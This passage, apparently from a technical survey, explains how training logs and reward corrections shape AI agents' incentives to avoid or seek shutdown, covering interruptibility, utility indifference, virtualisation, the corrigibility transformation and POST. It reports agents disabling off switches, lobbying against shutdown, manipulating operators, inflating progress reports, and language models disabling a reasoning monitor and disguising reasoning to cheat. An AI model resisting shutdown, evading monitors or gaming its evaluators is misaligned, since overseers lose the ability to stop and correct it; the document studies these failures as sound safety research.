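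The whisky task shows how ignoring modifications can hurt an agent's performance. Drinking earns a small reward, but afterwards random moves replace 90% of the agent's choices, which makes it much harder to reach the goal. Q-learning values the state after drinking as if the agent could still walk straight to the goal, so the agent learns to drink. The update rule doesn't distinguish an operator's override from a self-inflicted impairment, because in both cases the agent executes an action that its policy didn't choose.

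Langlois and Everitt point out that designers can treat stumbling and operator stops differently by choosing which action to record. If the log contains the action the agent proposed at each stumbling step, the stumbling becomes part of the environment's response, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. Similarly, if a coding agent breaks its own configuration so that later commands fail at random, the team should train on the commands the model proposed for those steps, but on the halt the system executed when an operator stops the agent. This works only if the modification depends on nothing about the policy beyond its action probabilities in the current state.

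### Tests with neural networks, several agents and a cart-pole

In the earlier gridworld experiments, the neural-network agent Rainbow ignored the off switch, while the policy-gradient agent A2C learned to disable it. Leike and colleagues had to change Rainbow's code to get this result. The interruption forced the agent to move up when it had proposed moving left, and the update had to use the move the agent actually made. They also switched off a standard feature of Rainbow that adds up several steps of observed reward before using an estimate. When Rainbow added up three steps, it soon learned to avoid the whisky, which means it had begun to account for modified actions. They trained each agent with 20 random seeds and dropped the worst-performing quarter of the runs, so the results are weak evidence about how often training goes wrong.

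For systems with several agents, El Mhamdi and colleagues call an update rule neutral if the interruption probability doesn't affect the rule itself or the outcomes recorded for a given state and combination of the agents' actions. Q-learning is neutral, but Sarsa isn't. With a neutral rule, agents that observe everyone's actions learn the same thing from each step with or without interruptions.

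Interruptions can affect even Q-learning when each agent sees only its own actions. In one example, two agents earn a reward of 1 only if they choose the same number, 0 or 1. The second agent currently prefers 1, explores with probability $\varepsilon$, and has to choose 1 when interrupted, which happens with probability $\theta$. If the first agent chooses 0, it earns the reward with probability $\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}(1-\theta)$, so its estimate depends on interruptions that it can't see. Teams that deploy several cooperating models could run into this problem if one model's log doesn't include interruptions of the others.

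Möhn's informal experiment with a cart-pole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, was inconclusive. Möhn interrupted Q-learning and Sarsa(λ), a version of Sarsa that spreads credit over many steps, whenever the cart moved more than 1 unit to the right. Each algorithm trained for at least 156 rounds of 200 episodes. With interruptions, the cart's average position shifted left from −0.07 to −0.16 under Q-learning and from −0.06 to −0.12 under Sarsa(λ).

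The larger shift under Q-learning seems to contradict the theory, but the experiment didn't meet the theory's conditions. The interruptions ended the episode instead of imposing another policy, and they happened every time the cart crossed the line. Möhn drew no firm conclusion and listed switching to an imposed policy as a next step.

### Policy gradients and language models

The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) finds that two policy-gradient methods, PPO and GRPO, dominate the training of language models. Value-based methods, off-policy training with a critic, and credit assignment by bootstrapping remain largely unexplored, according to the survey. These are the methods closest to Q-learning and Safe Sarsa.

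Shutdown affects a standard policy gradient through the observed return. Rainbow became sensitive to modified actions when it used three steps of observed reward, and a policy gradient usually uses the rewards from every step. On the rain log, it credits going outside with 0.5, as Sarsa does.

Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient, on one task in which the agent chooses among three actions worth 1, 0 and −1. A modification makes the agent more likely to execute the actions to which its policy gives low probability. The evolution strategy learned to favour the worst action and earned 0.55 on average. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices about evenly between the best and the middle action and earned −0.54. The result shows that a policy gradient can behave differently from both the algorithms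 that ignore modifications and those that maximise reward, although no real operator behaves like this modification. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of REINFORCE's behaviour to future work.

### What importance ratios correct

Many language-model pipelines call themselves off-policy because they train on logs from an older version of the model. They correct for the difference with an importance ratio, which compares how likely the new and old versions are to produce the logged actions. Hao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *InterQ-RL*, give the exact ratio for an agent that alternates its own actions with observations from its environment:

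$$\frac{P_\pi(\tau)}{P_\mu(\tau)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\mu(a_t \mid h_t)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the new policy, $\mu$ is the policy that generated the log, and $h_t$ is everything that came before action $a_t$. The probabilities of the environment's responses are the same for both policies, so they cancel in the ratio. If the pipeline treats a shutdown as an event in the environment, its probability cancels too.

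Suppose the old warehouse robot went outside on half its trips and the new one goes outside on 80%. Every outside trip in the rain log then gets a ratio of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, whether or not the operator stopped it. The weighted average for outside trips is (250 × 1.6 × 1)/(500 × 1.6) = 0.5, as before, so disabling the switch is still worth +0.5.

The result changes if the team treats the stop as an imposed action. In the rain log, a robot outside then carried a box with probability 0.5 and executed a stop with probability 0.5. A robot that always carries boxes would have probabilities of 1 and 0, so completed trips get a ratio of 1/0.5 = 2 and stopped trips get 0. Inverse-probability weighting uses the same weights. A policy gradient can therefore treat stops as Orseau and Armstrong do, but it then requires the stop probabilities and has the same variance problems as reweighting.

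Much recent work tries to keep ordinary importance ratios from becoming too extreme. According to *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026), CISPO clips the ratio for each token, GSPO clips a ratio averaged over the length of a response, and M2PO masks outlying tokens until the ratios vary less. These methods all adjust the comparison between two versions of the model, so none of them removes the loss of reward caused by a shutdown. A more basic difficulty, described in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL* (2026), is that the ratio becomes ambiguous if the pipeline no longer has the probabilities from the right version of the model.

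The advantage can also be out of date even when the ratio is correct. *COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows that the advantage of an early token still reflects how the old model continued from there. The method trains a critic and adjusts each later prediction error by that error's own clipped ratio. With exact ratios, the critic would learn the value of the new model's continuations instead of the old model's. But if people can still stop those continuations, the value includes the stops, so going outside in the rain is still worth 0.5.

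For a company like Cursor, even the correction for old data matters little. Jackson and colleagues write that shipping a checkpoint every few hours keeps their data almost entirely on-policy, and that off-policy training would make learning harder. The correction ratios therefore stay close to 1 and leave any penalty for being stopped nearly unchanged.

### Value-based training of language-model agents

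Some recent methods for language models do use suitable targets, although none of the projects below set out to study shutdown. *Robust Critics* (2026) trains a critic to help defend models against attacks spread over several turns of conversation. The critic learns from stored steps, and its target uses a next action drawn from the model's own policy:

$$r + \gamma\, Q(s', z'), \qquad z' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')$$

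This is Safe Sarsa's rule, where $z'$ is a guess at the user's intent. The critic is only a small linear layer on top of a frozen language model, so the example shows that the target is practical but doesn't show that it can train a whole agent. Hong, Liu and Ling (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, go further and train language-model agents off-policy without a policy gradient, using a critic that expresses its evaluations in words. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) analyses Q-learning that uses the model's output scores as value estimates.

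The choice of target matters just as much when a team trains only on stored logs. *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes two common options. One fits $Q$ to the rewards each run later collected, which gives 0.5 for going outside in the rain log. The other, Implicit Language Q-Learning, learns $Q$ together with a state value $V$, which it fits as an expectile. An expectile is an average that gives weight $\tau$ to underestimates and $1-\tau$ to overestimates, so a high $\tau$ moves $V$ towards the value of the best logged action.

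In the rain log, half the actions recorded outside are worth 1 and half are imposed stops worth 0. The expectile $V$ then satisfies $\tau(1-V) = (1-\tau)V$, so $V = \tau$. With $\tau = 0.7$, going outside is worth 0.7 and the robot correctly goes out, but disabling the switch still adds 0.3. If the team excludes the imposed stops when fitting $V$, $V$ rises to 1 and the incentive to disable the switch disappears.

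All these methods depend on accurate value estimates, which are hard to get for language models. *ProAct* (2026) explains that in traditional reinforcement learning, small networks can quickly collect millions of steps to train a critic. Language models produce far less data, so their critics give noisy estimates and training often becomes unstable.

*Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) reports faster learning and higher success rates when training treated a run cut short by the system as ending in a final state with a value of 0 than when it used the critic's estimate. This is a more direct obstacle, because a team that judged only by success rates would choose the value of 0 and bring back the penalty for being stopped.

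The results in *COPC* are more encouraging. Its method, which uses a corrected critic, beat the best competing method for training on old data by 2.0 points on mathematics and 2.8 on search tasks, and it kept its advantage when the data was 64 training steps old. Critics can therefore work for language models on data from older versions of the model. These benchmarks don't test whether critics are accurate enough in the states where people usually intervene.

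Memory causes a further difficulty. The theorems about Q-learning assume that the current state contains everything relevant, but a language model acts on its whole context, which may include the operator's intervention. In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026) studied simulated drones whose networks carry a memory from step to step. The drones were more likely to collide after a supervisor took over temporarily and then returned control, because the override had altered their memory. Giving the network separate information about interruptions cut these collisions by 74% in the best design. A language-model agent that resumes a stopped task may need similar help, even if its training gave it no incentive to avoid the stop.

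### What the log has to contain

A small error in recording stops can undo the neutrality of Q-learning. The table shows Q-learning applied to the two warehouse logs. The state includes the fault reading in every row except the last.

| How the log records a stopped trip | Value of going outside (rain, fault) | Value of disabling, rain | Value of disabling, fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| As an imposed stop, in the state where it happened | 1, 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
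| As the outcome of the carrying that the robot proposed | 0.5, 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| As the end of the task, with no state at the cut | 0.5, 0.5 | +0.5 | 0 |
| As an imposed stop, but without the fault reading | 1, 0.91 | 0 | −0.41 |

The log therefore needs the proposed action, the executed action and the state at the interruption. If whatever prompted the interruption also affects the outcome, the state has to include it, or Q-learning makes the same mistake as deletion.

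Finally, the log needs some uninterrupted visits to every region where people intervene. If the operator stops every faulty trip, the log has no data on what happens when a faulty robot carries on, so the network extrapolates the value of that action from similar states. If it estimates 1, as for a sound robot, going outside appears to be worth 1 instead of 0.5, and the robot wrongly goes out. Disabling the switch would reveal the failures and lower the estimated value of going outside to 0.5, which gives the robot an incentive of 0.5 to keep getting stopped. Q-learning is especially prone to such errors because it always picks the highest estimate.

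If the log meets these needs, the team keeps more of its data than with deletion or reweighting. In the rain log, the 250 stopped trips still show where going outside leads, and the 250 completed ones show what carrying a box is worth. However, this approach relies more on the estimates. In a task with hundreds of steps and one reward at the end, one-step targets pass that reward back through hundreds of estimates, and errors can build up. Using several steps of observed reward would reduce the number of estimates, but the team would have to cut each sequence off before the first imposed action to keep the stop out of the targets.

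## Paying interrupted trajectories what they would have earned

A policy gradient is computed from the reward that each run collected, so a shutdown affects what the model learns, which Q-learning can avoid. But the team can correct for this before training by adding to each interrupted trajectory the reward that the model could have expected from the rest of the task. If the added amount is right, the model loses no reward by being stopped, and everything it did before the stop stays in the training data.

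### Utility indifference

In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) describes a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The detonator offers little protection, because a very intelligent AI would first take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. Armstrong therefore imagines an AI that is indifferent to the detonator.

Soares and colleagues turned this indifference into a correction that the agent receives when somebody presses the button. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, give a general version for an agent that pursues one reward, $R$, up to step $t$ and another, $R'$, afterwards. Just after the change, the agent receives a corrective reward of

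$$C = V^*(R, h_{t+1}) - V(R', h_{t+1})$$

where $h_{t+1}$ is everything the agent has observed and done so far. The first term is the most it could have expected under the old reward, and it pays for what the change takes away. The second term is what the agent expects under the new reward. Subtracting it removes any advantage from preparing for the change.

Their example is a robot at a concert venue that hands out wristbands to adults at the door and later sells drinks to anyone wearing one. If the robot earns reward for both jobs, it gives everybody a wristband, because this increases its later sales. With the correction, those sales cancel out and no longer affect its decisions at the door, so it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough.

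Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent acts optimally for $R$ before the change and for $R'$ after it. Before the change, the agent's expected total is the value of $R'$ plus $C$, which equals $V^*(R)$ because the two $R'$ terms cancel. The theorem covers a change at a set time, but the same reasoning works for a stop that could come at any step. The reward added at a stop has to equal the average outcome the run would have had if it had continued, given everything that influenced both the stop and the outcome.

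### The step in the pipeline

A stopped model earns nothing more from its task, so the second term of $C$ is zero. If somebody stops the model after step $k$, the corrected return from step $t$ is

$$\tilde G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{k} r_i + \hat V(s_{k+1})$$

where $\hat V(s_{k+1})$ is a critic's estimate of what the model would have earned from the state at the cut if nobody had intervened. The team then subtracts the baseline and updates the weights as usual, leaving out the stop order and anything the operator did. Suppose a coding agent earns 1 if its finished code passes the tests and 0 otherwise. If somebody stops it when it has a 70% chance of passing, the run counts as 0.7. With a baseline of 0.5, the agent's actions get an advantage of +0.2 instead of −0.5. Masking the run would be the same as paying it 0.5.

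The estimate should be based on the current model's expected reward. The formula for $C$ instead uses the value of the best policy, which suits an agent that already acts optimally, but a model in training usually doesn't. If the model would pass the tests 60% of the time and the best policy would pass 90% of the time, a reward of 0.9 for being stopped is 0.3 more than the model would earn on average by carrying on.

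Reinforcement learning already uses this kind of bootstrapping at time limits. In one experiment in *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026), training episodes end after eight steps, and a critic's estimate replaces the reward that would have followed. A time limit depends only on the number of steps, so it gives no information about how the run was going. But a person who stops a model may have information that isn't available to the critic.

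The correction also connects to the learning rules that ignore interruptions. Armstrong and O'Rourke show that it is zero for Q-learning, whose target never contains the imposed action. For Sarsa it is

$$C = \alpha\gamma\big[Q(s', a_{\text{policy}}) - Q(s', a_{\text{imposed}})\big]$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Adding this to Sarsa's update replaces the operator's action with the one the policy would have chosen, which gives the same target as Safe Sarsa.

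### When to make the estimate

If the log records faults, an accurate estimate made at the moment of the stop is 1 for a trip stopped by rain and 0 for a faulty trip. When stopped trips receive these estimates as reward, disabling the switch is worth 0 in both versions, as in the earlier comparison of baselines. In the rain version, an accurate estimate made when the robot leaves is also 1, so the timing of the estimate makes no difference.

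In the fault version, nobody knows at departure whether a fault will develop, so the accurate estimate at that point is 0.5. If the team credits each of the 225 stopped trips with that amount, the outside average becomes (250 + 112.5)/500, or 0.725. Disabling the switch would lower the average to 0.5, so the value of disabling it is about −0.23. The robot therefore gains by being stopped. It also wrongly prefers outside trips to sorting, which earns 0.6.

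The estimate made at departure is a good forecast across all trips, but the operator stops only trips that have gone wrong after departure. A team could make this mistake with a coding agent by crediting each stopped session with the average score for similar requests.

Published versions of the formula differ in their first term. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) quotes the version from Soares and colleagues, which uses the value the agent expects if nobody presses the button. In the fault version, that is 0.91, the average for outside trips that nobody stopped, so the value of disabling the switch is −0.41, as with deletion. The forum note *indifference utility functions* instead uses the value expected if somebody presses the button but the change does not go through. For the stopped trips in the fault version, that is 0, which is correct. However, this value is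 hard to estimate from logs, because stop buttons usually work and few runs continue after a press.

The size of the error follows from the definition of the value of disabling. Suppose the operator stops a share $q$ of runs, which would have earned $\bar G_{\text{stopped}}$ on average, while the other runs earn $\bar G_{\text{rest}}$. Then

$$J(\text{no shutdown possible}) = q\,\bar G_{\text{stopped}} + (1-q)\,\bar G_{\text{rest}}$$

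$$J(\text{shutdown possible}) = q\,\hat V + (1-q)\,\bar G_{\text{rest}}$$

$$\text{value of disabling} = q\,(\bar G_{\text{stopped}} - \hat V)$$

The incentive is therefore the stop probability times the error in the estimate. Underestimates teach the model to avoid shutdown, and overestimates teach it to seek shutdown. In a run of many steps, the total incentive is found by multiplying the probability of a stop at each step by the average error at that step, then adding up the results.

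| Payment for a stopped outside trip | Amount (rain, fault) | Value of disabling, rain | Value of disabling, fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, as in the untreated log | 0, 0 | +0.5 | 0 |
| Value at the stop, faults recorded | 1, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Value expected at departure | 1, 0.5 | 0 | −0.23 |
| Average of outside trips that nobody stopped | 1, 0.91 | 0 | −0.41 |

As with masking, errors that average out to zero can still give a model a reason to get failing runs stopped and to keep good ones from being stopped.

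### A critic that learned from interrupted runs

The critic has to predict what a run would earn if nobody stopped it, but it is trained on runs that people could stop. A critic fitted to the untreated rain log values a robot outside at 0.5. Crediting each stopped trip with that amount raises the outside average to 0.75, but disabling the switch is still worth +0.25, so half of the old penalty remains in the new training data.

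Refitting the critic on the corrected returns helps. Its next estimate is 0.75, the one after that is 0.875, and later ones approach 1. More generally, if people stop a share $q$ of the runs in some state and the others earn $\bar G_{\text{completed}}$ on average, each refit gives

$$\hat V_{\text{new}} = (1-q)\,\bar G_{\text{completed}} + q\,\hat V_{\text{old}}$$

The estimate moves towards $\bar G_{\text{completed}}$, and each refit multiplies the remaining error by $q$. The team can repeat the refit on a single log without deploying the model again. But if people stop 90% of runs, as with the faulty trips, each refit removes only a tenth of the remaining error. If they stop every run, the estimate never changes, so any initial error remains.

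Refitting also can't replace missing sensor readings. Without them, the estimate in the fault version still settles at 0.91.

A model may also learn to influence the critic. Suppose a coding agent has a 20% chance of finishing its task, but its progress reports make the work sound nearly done and raise the critic's estimate to 0.6. If somebody stops the agent, it then receives 0.4 more than it could expect from continuing. A critic that relies on test results and the state of the files would be safer than one that relies on the agent's own account.

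### Reasons to route around the button

An AI system can still have a reason to avoid the shutdown button even when it is compensated exactly for the reward it would lose. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) studies a system with a 10% chance of having a sign error in its reward function. The system always obeys a shutdown order in the one state where the button works, and the designers give it the reward it would have expected from that state onward. It enters that state and lets the human shut it down if avoiding the state would slightly reduce its reward, but it avoids the state if doing so would bring a small gain.

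Such a gain is plausible because, as Carey points out, the system might find another use for the physical or computing resources the button takes up. In the example, the faulty system then causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases. That reduces the expected result by 2.5, more than the 2 points the human could gain at best.

The payment makes stopping and continuing equally good once the system reaches the button, but the system may still prefer to avoid the button for other reasons. If the warehouse robot could carry slightly more after removing its switch, it would still have a reason to remove it. Carey considers adjusting the payment until the system is also indifferent between reaching the button and avoiding it, but then its choice between them is undefined. Letting the human break every tie would make the system defer to the human wherever its actions affect the chance of shutdown, which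 defeats the purpose of giving it autonomy.

A practical response is to make tampering leave the agent worse off. Holtman simulated an agent running a car factory, with a correction that compensates it for the production it loses when people press a button. The agent left the button alone when pressing or disabling it reduced production in that step by 1%, but tampered with it when doing so raised production by 1%. Holtman suggests a design in which the agent may continue only while an operations centre keeps sending signed permission messages, so that disabling the mechanism would require stealing or cracking a key. A training team can also label tampering separately and penalise it.

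Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn that an agent could delete the correction without losing any expected reward. Holtman's simulated agent gave up its correction in exchange for six extra cars, then began lobbying to delay the button press. This problem matters less for training on logs, because the correction is part of the team's code, which the deployed model normally can't access.

### Preparing for a stop

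An indifferent agent has no reason to keep the switch working or to prepare for its use, and Holtman's simulations show what this can lead to. The factory earns 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car, until people press a button that means petrol production should stop. After that, each petrol car costs the agent 2. Without a correction, the agent diverts some production into lobbying to delay the press. Holtman's correction is

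$$f_c = V(R_N) - V(R_S)$$

where $R_N$ is the reward before the press, $R_S$ is the reward after it, and both values are calculated from the state at the moment of the press. With this correction, the agent stopped lobbying at every level of lobbying power shown. Two versions based on the older formula from Soares and colleagues failed this test. One agent lobbied to delay the press, and the other lobbied to bring it forward when its lobbying power was high.

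But the corrected agent also planned as if nobody would ever press the button. In one run, just before the press, it gave up a step of production to build a faster petrol line that it never used. In another, an outside process was going to disable its electric-car equipment at step 10. The agent could have prevented this by giving up one petrol car, but it didn't, and it produced nothing after the equipment failed.

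Holtman therefore adds a second term, a penalty of 10,000 whenever the agent would be unable to earn a minimum amount under $R_S$. This penalty led the agent to protect the equipment and kept it from building a second petrol line with a controller that didn't respond to stop signals. It wouldn't stop the agent from building an unstoppable line that made only petrol engines, because $R_S$ counts finished cars.

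A similar problem arises if somebody stops a coding agent halfway through moving a database. The agent receives the reward that the finished job would have earned, so leaving the data unusable doesn't lower its reward. The team has to separately score the condition in which the agent leaves its work, as with other conduct.

Causal indifference gives the agent a reason to prepare without a reason to influence the order. Carey and Everitt credit the idea to Taylor (2016) and write the objective as

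$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}^\pi[R_N \mid \text{do(continue)}] + \mathbb{E}^\pi[R_S \mid \text{do(stop)}]$$

Here "do" means that the instruction is set from outside, as in other path-specific objectives. The agent therefore has to perform well in both cases but can't change how much weight each one gets. A team could approximate this in simulated tasks by issuing stop orders on a random schedule and scoring how well the model handles them.

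According to Carey and Everitt, utility indifference works only if the agent can still obey a stop order, whatever it did earlier. Causal indifference requires only that some policy would obey, because the agent then has a reason to keep obedience possible. The agent therefore avoids creating helpers that ignore stop orders.

Both methods also assume that the human will ask for a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse. In one counterexample, an operator wants a shutdown half the time, but may fail to ask for one after being manipulated. Manipulation brings the agent a little extra reward, so under either method the agent chooses it. The operator's average utility is then −0.25, whereas shutting down at once would have given 0.

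### Letting the run continue in a simulation

Riedl and Harrison (2017), in *Enter the Matrix*, argue that the correct compensating reward is hard to compute and must also be assigned to the right states. Their alternative, virtualisation, replaces the estimate with a simulation. When somebody presses the interrupt button, the system switches the agent's sensor data to a virtual copy of its surroundings and sends its commands to a virtual body. The operator takes control of the real robot while the agent keeps earning reward in the simulation.

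By the time the agent returns to the real world, the operator may have moved the robot away from its task. To keep the agent from losing reward on the way back, the system first makes a copy of it. The copy controls the real robot but doesn't learn, while the original continues to learn in the simulation. When the real robot reaches a state with the highest reward the agent has ever received, the system ends the simulation and transfers what the original has learned to the real robot.

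Riedl and Harrison tested this with Q-learning on a grid where an agent earned 10 points per step in one cell and lost 1 per step elsewhere. A simulated human occasionally pressed a button, and the operator then moved the agent away. Training lasted 10,000 trials of 1,000 steps.

| Condition | Total reward per trial | Learned to disable the button |
|---|---|---|
| No interruptions | 9,967 | No |
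| Interruptions only after training | 5,655 | No |
| Interruptions during training | 9,945 | Yes |
| Virtualisation with gradual return | 9,967 | No |
| Virtualisation with immediate return | 9,758 | No |

With virtualisation and a gradual return, the agent received as much reward as if nobody had interrupted it, although the real robot spent 263 steps away from its task or on the way back. With an immediate return, the agent lost a little reward, which could still make disabling the button worthwhile. When the researchers moved the button and removed the penalty for being outside the rewarded cell, the agent with the immediate return disabled the button every time, while the agent with the gradual return did not.

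Riedl and Harrison have no formal proof that the method always works, and a grid is far easier to simulate than a warehouse or a software company. A simulation that is at all harder than the real task creates an incentive to avoid interruption, and one that is at all easier creates an incentive to seek it. In the fault version, if the simulator continued each stopped trip with a working robot, the trip would earn a reward of 1 instead of 0. The outside average would rise to 0.95, and the value of disabling the switch would be −0.45.

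A team that trains on logs can run the simulation later, from the saved state, and use the result as the interrupted trajectory's reward. The team then doesn't have to hide the interruption from the model while the model is working.

### The corrigibility transformation

Hudson goes further and replaces the reward for every action, whether or not anyone stops the run. The method applies to goal updates in general and treats shutdown as one kind of update. It has four steps:

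1. Give each action two versions, one that refuses updates, $a_0$, and one that accepts them, $a_1$. Refusing costs nothing.
2. Predict the total future reward of each action if the agent refused updates and continued to pursue its original goal.
3. Reward the action with that prediction, plus a small bonus $\delta$ if the agent chose the accepting version.
4. Give the reward as soon as the agent chooses, before it acts, and ignore all later rewards.

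For an action $a_i$ in state $s$, the new reward is

$$R_C(s,a_i) = Q(s,a_0) + \delta\cdot\mathbb{1}(i=1)$$

where $Q(s,a_0)$ is the prediction and $\mathbb{1}(i=1)$ is 1 if the agent accepts updates and 0 if it refuses. The free option to refuse makes any costly way of preventing a stop pointless, and the bonus then tips the choice towards accepting. The table applies this to the rain version, assuming that jamming the switch costs 0.05 and $\delta$ is 0.1.

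| Action | Original value | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go outside, refuse stops | 1 | 1 |
| Go outside, accept stops | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Jam the switch and go outside, refuse stops | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Jam the switch and go outside, accept stops | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| Sort boxes, accept stops | 0.6 | 0.7 |

The robot goes outside, leaves the switch alone and stops when the operator asks. In the fault version, going outside and accepting stops would earn 0.6, so the robot correctly prefers sorting, which earns 0.7.

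Hudson proves that the transformed goal is corrigible if the original goal places no intrinsic value on which goal the agent has. Corrigible here means that the agent's best actions would stay the same if it knew its goal would survive every update sent through the approved channels. Hudson also proves that, until the first update request, the agent does as well by the original goal as an agent that can refuse updates, provided the world responds to an action in the same way whatever goal the agent has. The proof doesn't rule out the agent preventing updates when doing so loses it nothing by its own goal, so the objection about routing around the button applies here too. Hudson recommends designing the update channel so that disrupting it would lose the agent at least a little value.

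The first experiment used a grid in which the agent had to cross two tiles, each with a 90% chance of shutting it down. One tile represented an approved shutdown channel and the other an unapproved one, and the agent could disable each with its own button. With both tiles active, the transformed agent accepted the approved shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, close to the maximum possible. An ordinary actor-critic agent accepted it in 6% and refused it in 78%. An agent that could not refuse shutdown disabled the approved tile in 63% of runs.

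In the second experiment, agents earned reward for picking fruit, but picking supervised fruits usually triggered an update. Where fruit was plentiful, the ordinary agent picked about 7.8 supervised fruits per episode and refused 95% of updates, while the transformed agent accepted 98%. An agent that couldn't refuse updates picked only 0.3 supervised fruits, and its harvest of ripe fruit fell from 8.1 to 5.4. This agent most resembles many deployed models, which can't refuse to be shut down but can avoid work that leads to it.

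Hudson also tested the idea on three language models by changing only the prompt. The models were given coding tests they could pass only by cheating, while a monitor read their reasoning and would shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases on average. With the corrigibility prompt, this fell to 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. The models cheated about as often as before.

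That prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, but without disabling it. The result therefore shows that the models can follow such an instruction. This is much weaker evidence than training on the transformed reward would provide. Hudson expects training to have a more robust effect but hasn't tested it on language models.

The main obstacle to training on logs is predicting what would happen if the model refused. When nobody requests a stop, accepting and refusing lead to the same outcome, so a completed run provides evidence about both. But if operators stop runs because of faults that the log doesn't record, the completed runs are more successful on average than the stopped runs would have been, and the critic overestimates what the stopped runs would have earned, as it does with ordinary compensation. To learn what happens after a refusal, Hudson suggests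 carrying out accepted updates only some of the time during training. For shutdowns, the team would have to do this in a simulator.

### How much of the reward becomes a guess

Compensation keeps all 500 outside trips in both warehouse logs, but the outcomes of 250 trips in the rain version and 225 in the fault version are the critic's predictions. The corrigibility transformation relies on predictions even more, because it uses a prediction as the reward for every action.

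Long tasks depend most on the critic. With the earlier example's 1% risk of a stop at each step, the critic supplies the outcome of 63% of hundred-step runs if the only reward comes at the end. If the reward arrives evenly across steps, the critic supplies about 5% of the total reward in ten-step tasks and 37% in hundred-step tasks. The same error in the estimate therefore creates a larger incentive on long tasks. The estimate is also likely to be worse on long tasks, because a stop near the beginning leaves more of the task to predict.

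A good estimate can be less noisy than a real outcome, since a run with a 70% chance of success counts as 0.7 instead of 0 or 1. But the estimate adds no evidence about how the task would have ended. If people stop most long runs, the model learns about finishing them mainly from the few that ended naturally and from the critic's generalisations.

A team can check the critic by cutting completed runs at random points and comparing its estimates with the rewards those runs went on to receive, but this tests the critic only on runs that nobody stopped. In the fault log without sensor readings, a critic that values every outside trip at 0.91 would match the average of the completed trips exactly, but its estimate for every stopped trip would be 0.91 too high.

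## Comparing only trajectories of the same length

Compensation fills in the missing part of an interrupted trajectory with an estimate, and any error in the estimate becomes an incentive to avoid or seek shutdown. A team could do without the estimate by ranking runs only against others of the same length, which can't teach a model that lasting longer is better. This approach has worked in experiments where the model chooses the length of its own runs. In deployment logs, operators choose the length, and the bias that deletion causes can return.

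### The condition and what it implies

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, states the goal as a condition called Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. The agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between any two of different lengths. Length means the number of steps before somebody shuts the agent down. All trajectories in which no shutdown signal ever arrives count as the same length, so two tasks completed without one have the same length even if one took ten steps and the other a hundred.

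Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X when offered both, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chips over plain mint. No single scale of value can represent these choices, because pistachio would have to equal both mint flavours in value, though one is worth more than the other. Such preferences are called incomplete. Soares and colleagues' proof that agents will usually have a reason to cause or prevent shutdown assumes complete preferences, as does an earlier proof by Thornley. Under POST, no improvement to the long trajectory makes the agent prefer it to the short one.

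Real agents choose between actions with uncertain results, so the argument needs further assumptions. The main one is that an agent with no preference between some outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. If a wheel determines which flavour you get and you don't mind which, you won't bribe the seller to bias it. From this and some technical conditions, Thornley proves Neutrality, the principle that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between trajectory lengths. The table shows an agent that cares only about making paperclips.

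| Action | Paperclips if stopped early | Paperclips if stopped late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90% chance) | 3 (10% chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10% chance) | 2 (90% chance) | 1.8 |

Resisting makes more paperclips on average, but allowing shutdown makes more at each length, so a neutral agent allows it.

Neutrality+ extends this to cases where neither action is better at every length. The agent chooses the action $X$ with the highest

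$$\sum_l u_l(X_l)$$

where $u_l(X_l)$ is the expected utility of $X$ if the trajectory has length $l$. Ordinary expected utility would multiply each term by the probability of that length. Without those probabilities, the agent acts like a person who is certain that nothing they do can affect when they die.

The conclusion that a neutral agent won't resist shutdown also depends on resistance making it harder for the agent to achieve its goal. Thornley thinks it almost always does, because resources used to resist can't go towards that goal. An exception is an agent that builds a factory on top of its shutdown button because that happens to be the best site. For such cases, Thornley proposes having several ways to shut the agent down. The proofs don't establish whether language models satisfy the other assumptions, so that has to be tested empirically.

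### A reward that falls with repetition

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, propose a way to train agents to satisfy POST, called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories, or DReST. It has four steps:

1. Run the agent many times in the same environment, without letting it remember earlier runs.
2. Let it choose the length of each run, for example with a button that delays shutdown.
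3. Divide the reward it collects by the most it could have collected at that length.
4. Multiply the result by a factor that shrinks each time the agent repeats a length.

In run $i$, a reward of $c$ becomes

$$\lambda^{\,a-\frac{i-1}{k}}\cdot\frac{c}{m}$$

where $a$ is the number of earlier runs with the same length, $k$ is the number of available lengths, $m$ is the most the agent could collect at that length, and $\lambda$ is a constant between 0 and 1.

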